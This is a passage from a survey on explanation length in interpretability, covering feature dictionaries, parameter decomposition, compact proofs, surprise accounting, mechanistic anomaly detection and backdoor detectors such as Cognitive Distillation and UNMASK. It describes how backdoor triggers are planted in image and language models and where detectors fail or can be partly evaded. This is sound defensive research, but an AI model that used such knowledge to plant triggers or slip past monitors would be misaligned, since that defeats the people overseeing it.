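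A short description may also be hard to read, like a compressed file in which nobody can understand one line without unpacking the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each. Without this, a reader might have to learn how each pair of features interacts, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs, far too many for a person. An ordinary autoencoder meets the requirement because its decoder adds up the directions of the active features. A decoder that combined them in more complicated ways might need fewer bits, but a reader could no longer understand the features one at a time.

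Additivity concerns how the features rebuild the activations. The model may still combine the features in other ways afterwards, so a reader could understand "low income" and "large debts" separately without knowing that a refusal needed both.

To see which dictionaries the principle selects, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with many active features had learned dots and small fragments. Those with very few had learned nearly whole digits that resembled individual training images. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features looked like pen strokes and could each be used in several digits. Choosing the lowest count of active features would have selected the memorised digits instead. The autoencoders described the images themselves, so the experiment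 doesn't test explanations of a network's decisions.

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, can also improve sparsity without shortening the description. Consider two features, A and B, each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can list A and B, or it can split them into "only A", "only B" and "both". The split always lowers the average number of active features, because an input with both now activates one feature instead of two. Whether it saves bits depends on how often A and B occur together. The figures below are the average number of bits per input under the most efficient code for each feature.

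| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average active features | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (correlated) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs (correlated) | only A, only B, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting lowers the count but lengthens the description when the features are independent. If they usually occur together, "both" is a useful concept to include in the dictionary.

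A hierarchy can raise the feature count while shortening the description. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", so a robin activates one feature. A decoder could instead send "animal" first and, only if an animal is present, send whether it is a bird. This arrangement seems more natural to a person, but describing a robin now takes two features. If 20% of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, the average description length nevertheless falls from 0.94 to 0.92 bits.

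### Describing the parameters that a decision uses

Activations are the results of a network's computation. The parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do the computing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the full list of parameters $\theta^*$ into components that add up to the original:

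$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c .$$

Each component should be a mechanism that the network uses on only some inputs. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The parameters for this fact may be spread across several layers, but they would form one component, and removing it should not change the network's answers to questions about other things.

The method looks for components that give a short description of what the network uses on each input $x$. In its ideal form, it minimises

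$$\sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big),$$

where $l$ runs over the network's weight matrices. The term $\log_2 C$ pays for naming an active component. The other term pays for its complexity. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in the activations and writes a single direction, and higher ranks handle more directions at once. Without the second term, the method could declare the whole network to be one component.

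The researcher chooses $\alpha$, and this choice affects the count. Take two rank-one pieces, and let $q$ be the fraction of the inputs using either piece that use both. As separate components, they cost $(1+q)(\log_2 C + \alpha)$ bits per input on average. As one component, they cost $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$. Merging them is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

With 1,024 components, $\log_2 C$ is 10. If $\alpha$ is also 10, merging pieces saves bits when they appear together more than half the time. If $\alpha$ is 40, they must appear together more than 80% of the time. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges and every decision has a count of one.

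Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly, so ordinary training can't minimise them directly. In the version Braun and colleagues mainly used, the researcher sets the average number of active components beforehand, so the count is partly an input to the method. Training then makes that many components reproduce the output. When they tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms, it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

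In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) removed the need to choose the number of components. Their method uses only rank-one pieces, which take far less memory, and trains a second network to predict how important each piece is on each input. The method scales down the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. This worked on the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones, but they did not try it on a language model trained on ordinary text.

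*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used the next version of the method to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing unimportant pieces of the network at random, this version uses an adversary to search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The network's output has to survive those removals too. This requirement is close to the definition of a sufficient set, with pieces of the network in place of facts about an applicant.

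They use a fake decomposition to explain why the test must be so strict. For every training text, one could invent a component that produces the model's output on that text and does nothing else. Exactly one component would be active each time, and the output would match perfectly, but the components would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The strict test rules this out because the components for other texts would interfere whenever the adversary left them switched on.

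The decomposition of the real model had 9,972 pieces in use, and on average 205 of them were active at each position in the text. Naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits, at 13.3 bits each. A prediction can also draw on earlier positions, so more than 205 pieces may contribute to one predicted word.

The 205 pieces also leave a lot unexplained. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on only the pieces marked as important, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. They also used an adversary to search for harmful removals, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore matter a great deal, so the 205 are not a sufficient set in the strict sense. Bushnaq and colleagues argue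 that it would be unreasonable to require complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny, normally harmless effects from many unused parts. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

### Proof length and the strength of the guarantee

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it shortens a proof about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all worked in much the same way. Each gave about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copied the number that received the most attention.

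A proof in this setting is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy. The simplest one runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and needs no understanding of the network. An explanation allows shortcuts. For instance, if the order of the input numbers hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst order and skip the others. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and measured their length by the number of arithmetic operations. The table below shows four of them, and its last column gives roughly how many numbers about the network's behaviour the explanation leaves open.

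| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

Using the network's structure made the second proof about four million times shorter than the first and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortening lowered the guarantee much more. Length alone is a poor measure of an explanation, because the last two proofs are about equally long but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other, and the shortest proof of all guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

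The results also link faithfulness to the strength of the guarantee. To get the shortest proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced the matrix that controls attention with its largest rank-one part. Across the 151 networks, the guarantee was stronger where this part was closer to the full matrix, even among proofs of the same length. They note that shorter proofs generally depart further from what the network computes. This weakens the guarantee, because a proof must assume the worst possible value for everything the explanation omits. A bare count of an explanation's parts has no such penalty. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly presents the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

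The worst-case assumption is also the method's main weakness. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and approximating the whole product gives a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. A large language model has many more steps at which such errors can build up.

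### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on explanations of neural networks, supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. Its alternative is the heuristic explanation, which treats the parts of a system as unrelated until someone points out a pattern. For example, one can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, without proving anything about π. The estimate may change when someone finds more structure. For the networks that find the largest number, the centre's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

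*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* grades heuristic explanations in bits. An explanation's total surprise is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things just happened to be so, plus the surprise that remains once one knows the explanation. The first corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to the looseness of its guarantee, but here both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

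The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves have seven gates each and use the same inputs, and a final gate joins them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
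| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, which makes one bit of surprise per input.

The final gate could have been AND or OR, so specifying OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four. Each TRUE then carries only $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$ bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256.

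The next step compares the NOT gates in the two halves, which have 15 matching places where a NOT gate could be. At the eight places next to the inputs, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other doesn't. At the other seven, the halves agree. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits. Matching signals therefore start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are still treated as random, the correlation shrinks by half at each of three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both signals are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.21875, so the chance that the output is TRUE rises to 0.78125. This saves 15.08 bits, slightly more than the 15 needed to state the pattern.

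On its own, the pattern of NOT gates seems to help very little, and a search that kept only large improvements would discard it. It becomes useful when combined with the last pattern: wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, since "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is therefore TRUE for any input, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise is left about the output.

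The circuit in the example was built by making a random top half, copying it in negated form and joining the two with OR, so barring a fluke, there is no further pattern to find. As a general check, the Alignment Research Center suggests that when the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing a behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The concept count of this circuit's decisions is zero, because the output is TRUE whatever the inputs. That count is correct and could help someone who wants to know which inputs matter, but unlike the 23 bits, it doesn't explain why the output never changes.

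Surprise accounting resembles model selection by description length, and the centre compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that balances a statistical model's fit against its number of parameters. In model selection, however, the analyst may replace the circuit. Given the 256 inputs and outputs as data, the analyst would choose a simpler circuit, such as "always TRUE", which predicts every output but doesn't explain the original circuit. In surprise accounting, the analyst keeps the circuit and looks for the explanation of its behaviour that takes the fewest bits. If a network has simply memorised its facts, that explanation may be a lookup table, which the centre accepts when no other explanation takes fewer bits.

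### Checking whether the usual explanation still applies

A bank's network might refuse most applicants for low income and one because a planted code word appears on her form. Each refusal depends on one concept, and the two explanations could be equally short, but the usual explanation doesn't cover the second refusal. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such cases. It starts from decisions that people trust, works out what normally produces them inside the network, and flags a new decision if something else produced it. It doesn't use the length of the explanation or require anyone to guess beforehand what the fault will look like.

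The method depends on the trusted decisions. If the bank's network had been refusing people because of their postcodes all along, postcodes would be part of the usual explanation, and the method would not flag those refusals. It may also flag decisions that are unfamiliar but harmless.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple detectors on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group (such as "Alice") and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then had to pick out the cases with names from Bob's group among harder questions, with names they had not seen.

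The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 50% is guessing. One detector counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted ones. On Llama it averaged 73.7%. A standard statistical measure of how far the activations lie from the trusted average did about as well, at 74.1%. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the features added almost no information beyond the raw activations.

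The results were more uneven than the averages show. On addition, the feature-counting detector reached 99.8%. On classifying text as positive or negative, the average over all detectors was 53% for Llama and 49% for Mistral, even though the faulty behaviour on that task was strong. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that detection usually became harder when they increased the number of names. This suggests that detectors in the original set-up had partly been recognising "Alice" instead of a change in reasoning.

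These detectors only measure whether activations look unusual. None of them contains an explanation of why the model normally answers correctly, so the experiment is a weak test of the Alignment Research Center's proposal. The centre plans to train an explanation alongside the model, adjusting the explanation to reduce total surprise, and then check new decisions against it. An algorithm would do the checking, so the explanation could be as large as the model and unreadable to people.

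*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the centre's returning executive director, describes how far off this is. We can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by running it, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The plan relies on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so training could do both. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he expects a significant chance of knowing within six to twelve months.

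### Length depends on the language

All these lengths depend on how the analyst chooses to write explanations down. The explanation with twenty features from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 280 bits. If the analyst adds one new entry that stands for all twenty together, the length drops to 14 bits and the count drops to one, even though the model hasn't changed.

Including the dictionary's own length in the total blocks the simplest version of this trick. Defining the new entry takes 280 bits, so the total for one decision rises from 280 bits to 294. If the same twenty features explain two decisions, the total falls from 560 bits to 308. A new entry therefore shortens the total only if it is used more than once. This is a good reason to measure many decisions with one dictionary, and to distrust a short explanation in terms that someone devised for a single case.

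A theorem limits how much the choice of general-purpose programming language can change the length of the shortest program for a given output. Because a program in one language can include a translator for another, the difference is at most the length of the translator, whatever the output. But a translator may take thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't help in deciding between 280 and 300 bits. It also doesn't apply to a list of features, because a feature dictionary is not a programming language.

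The methods above all involve such choices. Counting the final OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. In parameter decomposition, $\alpha$ decides when two pieces become one. Even the rank of a matrix is an imperfect measure of complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which a single rank-one piece can hold eight separate circuits, only one of which is in use at a time. Similarly, in some of their real decompositions, one piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They added a penalty on pieces that are active too often, which makes such pieces more likely to split, but they say that there is still no general measure of computational simplicity.

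The objection applies most strongly to fixed thresholds, such as a rule that any explanation under 100 bits is suspicious. It applies less to comparisons between decisions when the analyst has chosen the dictionary and the number of bits assigned to each concept beforehand.

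## Tests with planted triggers, known errors and unfamiliar inputs

To test whether bad decisions tend to have small explanations, researchers need decisions they already know are bad. With image classifiers, they have planted triggers in the training data, collected images that the network gets wrong, and shown the network images unlike its training data. Decisions caused by planted triggers mostly had unusually small explanations, but errors and decisions on unfamiliar images had large ones.

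### From Neural Cleanse to Cognitive Distillation

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a pattern, such as a small chequered square, to some of the training images and labelling those images "ship". The trained network then classifies images without the square normally but labels any image with the square "ship".

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, checks a whole network for backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any image to that class. Making any photograph pass for a ship normally takes a large change, but a small square is enough if the network has been trained to label images containing that square as ships. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious. The method doesn't show which images contain a trigger, and it is slow when there are many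 classes.

Cognitive Distillation applies a similar idea to single decisions. It comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, and is the most direct test so far of whether a small explanation is a suspicious one. The method gives an image $x$ a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and mixes the image with a random colour $\delta$:

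$$x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1 - m) \odot \delta .$$

A pixel with a mask value of 1 keeps its original colour, and a pixel with a value of 0 takes the random colour, which changes at every step of the search. Over 100 steps, the search adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_{cp}) \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta\, TV(m).$$

The first term penalises any change in the network's output (its scores for all classes or the activations of a late layer). The second term penalises the sum of the mask values. The third, called total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the mask forms smooth regions that are easier to interpret.

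The random colour matters because replacing pixels with a fixed colour can give misleading results. When the researchers replaced removed pixels with black, removing a black pixel changed nothing, so the search dropped the black parts of a black-and-white trigger and the dark parts of a horse.

The size of the explanation is $\lVert m \rVert_1$, the sum of the mask values. The method flags an image if this sum is at or below a threshold $t$. A defender who has some images known to be clean can set $t = \mu - \gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of their mask sizes and $\gamma$ controls how strict the test is.

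This size isn't quite a concept count, because a hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.1 add up to the same total as ten pixels with a value of 1. The search also doesn't prove that the kept pixels are a sufficient set, because it tries only a hundred plain colours in place of the rest of the image.

### Detecting twelve kinds of trigger

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 12 attacks, 3 datasets and 6 network architectures, with triggers in 5% of the images, but they didn't try every combination. They ran 11 of the attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, but only one on traffic signs and two on larger photographs, so the results mostly concern CIFAR-10.

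Many of the triggers, such as a photo filter or a faint cartoon blended into the picture, covered the whole image, but their masks were still smaller than those of clean images. To check that the masks had captured the part that mattered, the researchers cut eight of these triggers down to the area under the mask, about 40% of the image. They restored the original pixels elsewhere and trained new networks on the result. The attacks worked almost as well as before, and three worked slightly better.

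They conjecture that a network learns the simplest clue in a trigger and ignores the rest, which would explain why a trigger's visible size is a poor guide to how much of it the network uses. But 40% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 410 pixels, so these explanations are small only compared with those of clean images. An overseer who saw one without that comparison would have no reason to find it suspicious.

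Cognitive Distillation's average AUROC was 96.45% on training images and 94.90% on test images. The best averages among the other methods were 84.62% and 82.51%. Cognitive Distillation didn't have the highest AUROC in every case, as these results for CIFAR-10 training images show.

| Attack | Trigger | Cognitive Distillation | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small square | 94.03% | 97.89% |
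| SIG | Wave pattern over the image | 96.91% | 97.42% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 95.69% | 96.31% |
| Smooth | Smoothed pattern over the image | 91.09% | 82.11% |
| Nashville | Photo filter | 98.10% | 89.26% |

STRIP beat Cognitive Distillation in the first row, which is surprising because a small square seems like the ideal trigger for a method that looks for small masks. STRIP blends an image with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It was much less consistent than Cognitive Distillation, which worked fairly well on every attack. On the photo filter, STRIP scored 51.62%, which is close to guessing.

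The averages also combine very different results from different networks. With the same small square and dataset, the AUROC was 100% on ResNet-18 and 74.10% on PreActivationResNet-101, a deeper network. Attackers who know about the method can partly evade it, but doing so makes the trigger more visible or the attack less reliable.

### Small masks in photographs of faces

A planted trigger is an artificial shortcut, so the same method might also find shortcuts that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, such as gender, hair colour and glasses. They trained a classifier for each attribute, picked out the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest masks, and checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare in that group.

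If a share $P_j$ of all photographs has attribute $j$, and a share $P_{ij}$ of the photographs with the smallest masks for classifier $i$ has it, the score is

$$s(j,i) = \frac{P_{ij} - P_j}{\max(P_j,\, 1 - P_j)} .$$

Suppose 15% of all photographs show blond hair, compared with 90% of those with the smallest masks. The score is then $(0.90 - 0.15)/0.85 = 0.88$, close to the maximum of 1.

For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores. Earlier researchers had found that networks use both to predict gender in CelebA, so the small masks led to a known shortcut. This is encouraging because the masks were computed without any attribute labels. However, labels were still needed to recognise what the photographs had in common, so a shortcut without a label, such as the lighting in a studio portrait, would not have appeared in the results.

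The study has no measured error rate for CelebA because nobody knew which photographs the classifier had judged by a shortcut. A reader therefore can't tell how many of the suggested biases are false, or how many real ones the method missed. In tests with planted triggers, the researchers knew which images were bad and could count how many the method caught.

The score could also flag attributes the classifier ignores, because it compares the selected photographs with the whole dataset. Suppose 60% of the photographs show women, and two-thirds of the women but none of the men wear heavy makeup, so makeup appears in 40% of all photographs. If the photographs with the smallest masks were a random group of women, makeup would appear in 67% of them and score $(0.67 - 0.40)/0.60 = 0.44$, even if the classifier ignored it. This effect is too weak here to explain a score near 1, but it could produce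 moderate scores. The score can also miss cases where the classifier relies on an attribute being absent. An attribute found in 15% of photographs scores only −0.18 even if none of the selected photographs has it.

A better test would edit the makeup or hair colour in a photograph and see whether the classifier's output changes. Even if it does, the cue might be a good one. One of the strongest associations in the study was between beards and being male, and a beard is good evidence that a face is a man's.

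### Wrong answers with larger explanations

VeriX+ measures explanation size differently and gave the opposite result. It builds on VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022, *VERIX*), which was designed to find verified minimal sets of the bounded kind, where the free pixels may change only slightly. For a handwritten 2, such a set includes part of the white stroke and some of the black background. Turning background pixels white on the left or in the middle could change the digit into a 0 or a 3, so the network depends on those pixels staying black.

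Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared right and wrong decisions on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They let each free pixel change by up to 5% of its range. They also tested images they had altered to fool a network, and a second network whose training data included such images (adversarial training). The table gives the average number of pixels in the set.

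| Network | Images | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Original | 177 | 399 |
| Ordinary training | Altered | 466 | 562 |
| Adversarial training | Original | 128 | 311 |
| Adversarial training | Altered | 299 | 536 |

In every row, wrong decisions needed more pixels than correct ones, but no single threshold would work for every row. The ordinary network needed 466 pixels for the altered images it got right, more than it needed for the original images it got wrong. A large set might therefore mean that the answer is wrong, or that someone has tampered with the picture and the network got it right anyway.

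As in the comparison with FAME, the averages leave out images whose sufficient set is empty. This makes little difference for the ordinary network, because only 4% of its right decisions and 0.3% of its wrong ones on original images had empty sets. For the adversarially trained network, the shares were 52.3% and 2%. Counting those images as zero would lower its averages from 128 to about 61 pixels for right decisions and from 311 to about 305 for wrong ones. Wrong decisions would then need five times as many pixels as right ones instead of 2.4 times, so leaving these images out made the signal look weaker.

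Wu and colleagues tested whether size could identify individual errors. They took 500 right and 500 wrong decisions from each of two datasets and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them using the size of the set and the network's confidence in its answer. The classifier was correct for 82% of the digits and 73% of the traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers describe size alone as competitive with confidence alone. But getting the confidence takes a single run of the network, while VeriX+ can take minutes. For catching errors, size is worth that much time only if adding it is much more accurate than using confidence alone.

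Size did better at identifying unfamiliar inputs. The researchers gave a digit network 300 digits, 300 traffic signs and 300 photographs from CIFAR-10, all in greyscale and with the same dimensions. The network had to classify each image as a digit. Size separated the traffic signs from the digits with an AUROC of 98% and the photographs from the digits with an AUROC of 93%, better than confidence in both cases. This was a fairly easy test, since a white stroke on a black background looks very different from a photograph. Average brightness might have separated many of the images too. Handwritten letters would have been harder to separate from digits.

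These networks are also very small. Some support for the result comes from a different kind of network, which compares parts of a picture with prototypes, or stored parts of training images. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, computed sufficient sets of prototypes instead of pixels and also found that larger sets often went with wrong predictions.

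Prototype networks usually explain a decision by showing the few prototypes that matched best. Soria and colleagues use two pictures of penguins to show why this can mislead. Each match adds points to one or both species, and the network chooses the species with more points.

| Prototype | Points for emperor | Points for royal | Match in picture 1 | Match in picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
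| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal penguin's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal penguin's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In picture 1, the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47, and the explanation with one prototype is "it has a royal penguin's beak". The same prototype is the best match in picture 2, and matches equally strongly, but the emperor penguin wins by 137 to 115. The one-prototype explanation applies to both pictures, although the decisions differ.

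Listing the two best matches for picture 1 fixes the problem, because a reader then knows that the royal beak scored 8, the emperor's neck patch scored 3, and everything else scored at most 3. If no match score can be negative, the royal penguin must win by at least 14 points. The concept count is therefore two, and the second concept is evidence for the species that lost. Someone looking only for reasons in favour of "royal penguin" would miss that the decision depends on the neck patch being faint.

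### Why small and large can both be warning signs

Cognitive Distillation looks for the part of an image that gives the same output when noise replaces the rest, while VeriX+ finds how many pixels must stay exactly as they are when the others can change slightly. The VeriX+ count depends mostly on how close the image is to the decision boundary, where the network would switch to another answer. Wu and colleagues point out that changing any one pixel in a VeriX set can move the image across that boundary if the pixels outside the set change too.

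An invented example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a network gives points to each possible digit, and its answer for an image leads the next-best answer by $L$ points. Noise removes whatever points a pixel contributed. A slight change to a free pixel can lower the lead by at most 0.01 points. The network can then free $L/0.01$ of the 784 pixels before the lead might disappear, so the number to hold fixed is

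$$784 - \frac{L}{0.01}.$$

| Image | Source of the lead | Lead | Pixels that give the same output | Pixels to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit, right answer | 300 pixels | 6 | 300 | 184 |
| Messy digit, wrong answer | 300 pixels | 4 | 300 | 384 |
| Digit with a planted trigger | 10 pixels | 6 | 10 | 184 |

Only the first count picks out the trigger, and only the second picks out the ordinary error. The messy digit needs more fixed pixels because its lead is small. The trigger produces a large lead, so the image is as far from the decision boundary as a clear digit, even though the answer is wrong.

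The difference therefore comes partly from the measure and partly from the kind of fault. Networks often make ordinary errors on images that could belong to either of two classes, whereas attackers design triggers to override everything else in the image. The example suggests that VeriX+ would be poor at finding triggers and Cognitive Distillation poor at finding ordinary errors. Neither team tested this, so it would be useful to run both methods on the same images.

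The boundary explanation also fits the other results in the VeriX+ experiment. Altered images, which are close to a boundary by design, needed larger sets. Adversarial training, which makes decisions harder to change, gave smaller sets and many more empty ones. An overseer who uses a bounded count as a warning sign is therefore mainly measuring how fragile a decision is. This is useful, but a robust decision can still depend on a bad reason.

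### How the findings held up in later tests

Huang, the lead researcher behind Cognitive Distillation, tested it again on a harder problem with Erfani and colleagues in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). They used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions from the web. Attackers need to alter far less of its training data, and in some attacks 0.01% was enough. The table gives some of the results for two image networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The last two columns give AUROCs for mask size and for a much simpler measure, the distance from an image to its near neighbours in the network's activations.

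| Network | Attack | Attack success | Mask size | Distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Small patch | 100.0% | 97.17% | 99.75% |
| ResNet-50 | Small patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 48.68% | 96.75% |
| ViT-B/16 | Photo filter | 41.4% | 95.36% | 99.06% |
| ViT-B/16 | One chosen image, no trigger | 100.0% | 54.63% | 95.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | Small patch | 99.8% | 8.40% | 98.48% |

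On ResNet-50, the original finding held up well, with AUROCs above 95% for nine of the ten attacks. The exception was an attack that added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target, and left the captions unchanged. Huang and colleagues suggest that the varied captions may have made the link between the patch and the target more complex.

On the transformer, mask size had an average AUROC of only 62% over the ten attacks. Some of those attacks rarely worked, and a trigger that the network hardly uses can't be expected to produce a distinctive mask. But the small patch worked 99.8% of the time, and its AUROC was 8.40%, which means that an image with the patch nearly always had a larger mask than a clean image. The difference in mask size reversed even though the method and the type of trigger were the same. A defender who flagged small masks would have done much worse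 than guessing, and without known triggers to test on, she could not have known to flag large ones instead.

Distance to neighbours beat mask size on all but one of the 20 combinations of network and attack. The exception was a chosen image on ResNet-50, where the two were nearly equal. Measuring distance took 15 minutes, compared with 11.2 hours for mask size on the same hardware. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues found that counting unfamiliar features in language models did no better than a standard measure of distance. In both cases, the suspicious inputs were unusual in ways a researcher could detect without explaining any of the model's decisions.

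The distance method also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Huang and colleagues looked through the most unusual images in a public dataset of captioned pictures and noticed that pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption appeared 798 times. They then used a version of Neural Cleanse to recover a small pattern that made networks answer "birthday cake". The pattern worked 92.38% of the time on their own model and 98.92% on a public model from the OpenCLIP project when it was added to unrelated test images. Searching for a small pattern was useful here for confirming a suspicion raised by the distance method, which takes less computation.

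Other recent detectors hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes, without counting how many parts are enough. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) covers parts of an image and tracks changes in an encoder's output, the list of numbers that represents the image. Its results depend on the unit, as counts do. With an 8 × 8 grid, which has larger pieces than a 16 × 16 grid, it raised significantly fewer false alarms but missed slightly more triggers. Covering the whole image sharply increased false alarms, because the encoder's output then changes a lot for clean images too.

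*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector called UNMASK. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in hidden tokens, so they can handle an input with a token missing. UNMASK hides tokens in the prompt and measures how much each one affects the model's prediction of the answer. It combines this with an estimate of whether the token fits its context or looks inserted. Across 40 settings, with two attacks and four models, it caught 99.3% of triggers on average with 5% false alarms. The best defence adapted from other types of model caught 54.8%.

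This supports the idea that a planted trigger has an unusually strong effect on the output, but it doesn't show that a low concept count is suspicious. A single word can also have a very strong effect on a sound answer, such as "not" in a question about which of two statements is true. UNMASK avoids some of these false alarms by checking whether the word belongs in the sentence, which a concept count doesn't measure.

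### How many flags would be right

When bad decisions are rare, most of the decisions that even a good detector flags can be false alarms. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, then among a million decisions it would flag 900 bad ones and 49,950 good ones. About 98% of its flags would be wrong.

| Decisions | Number | Flagged |
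|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 900 |
| Good | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged decisions are bad, or about 1.8%, so an overseer would have to examine 56 of them, on average, to find a bad one.

Catching more of the bad decisions would barely raise the share of flags that are right. With UNMASK's detection rate of 99.3% and the same 5% false alarm rate, that share would be 1.9%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more, to half if the detector caught 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flagged only about 0.09% of good ones.

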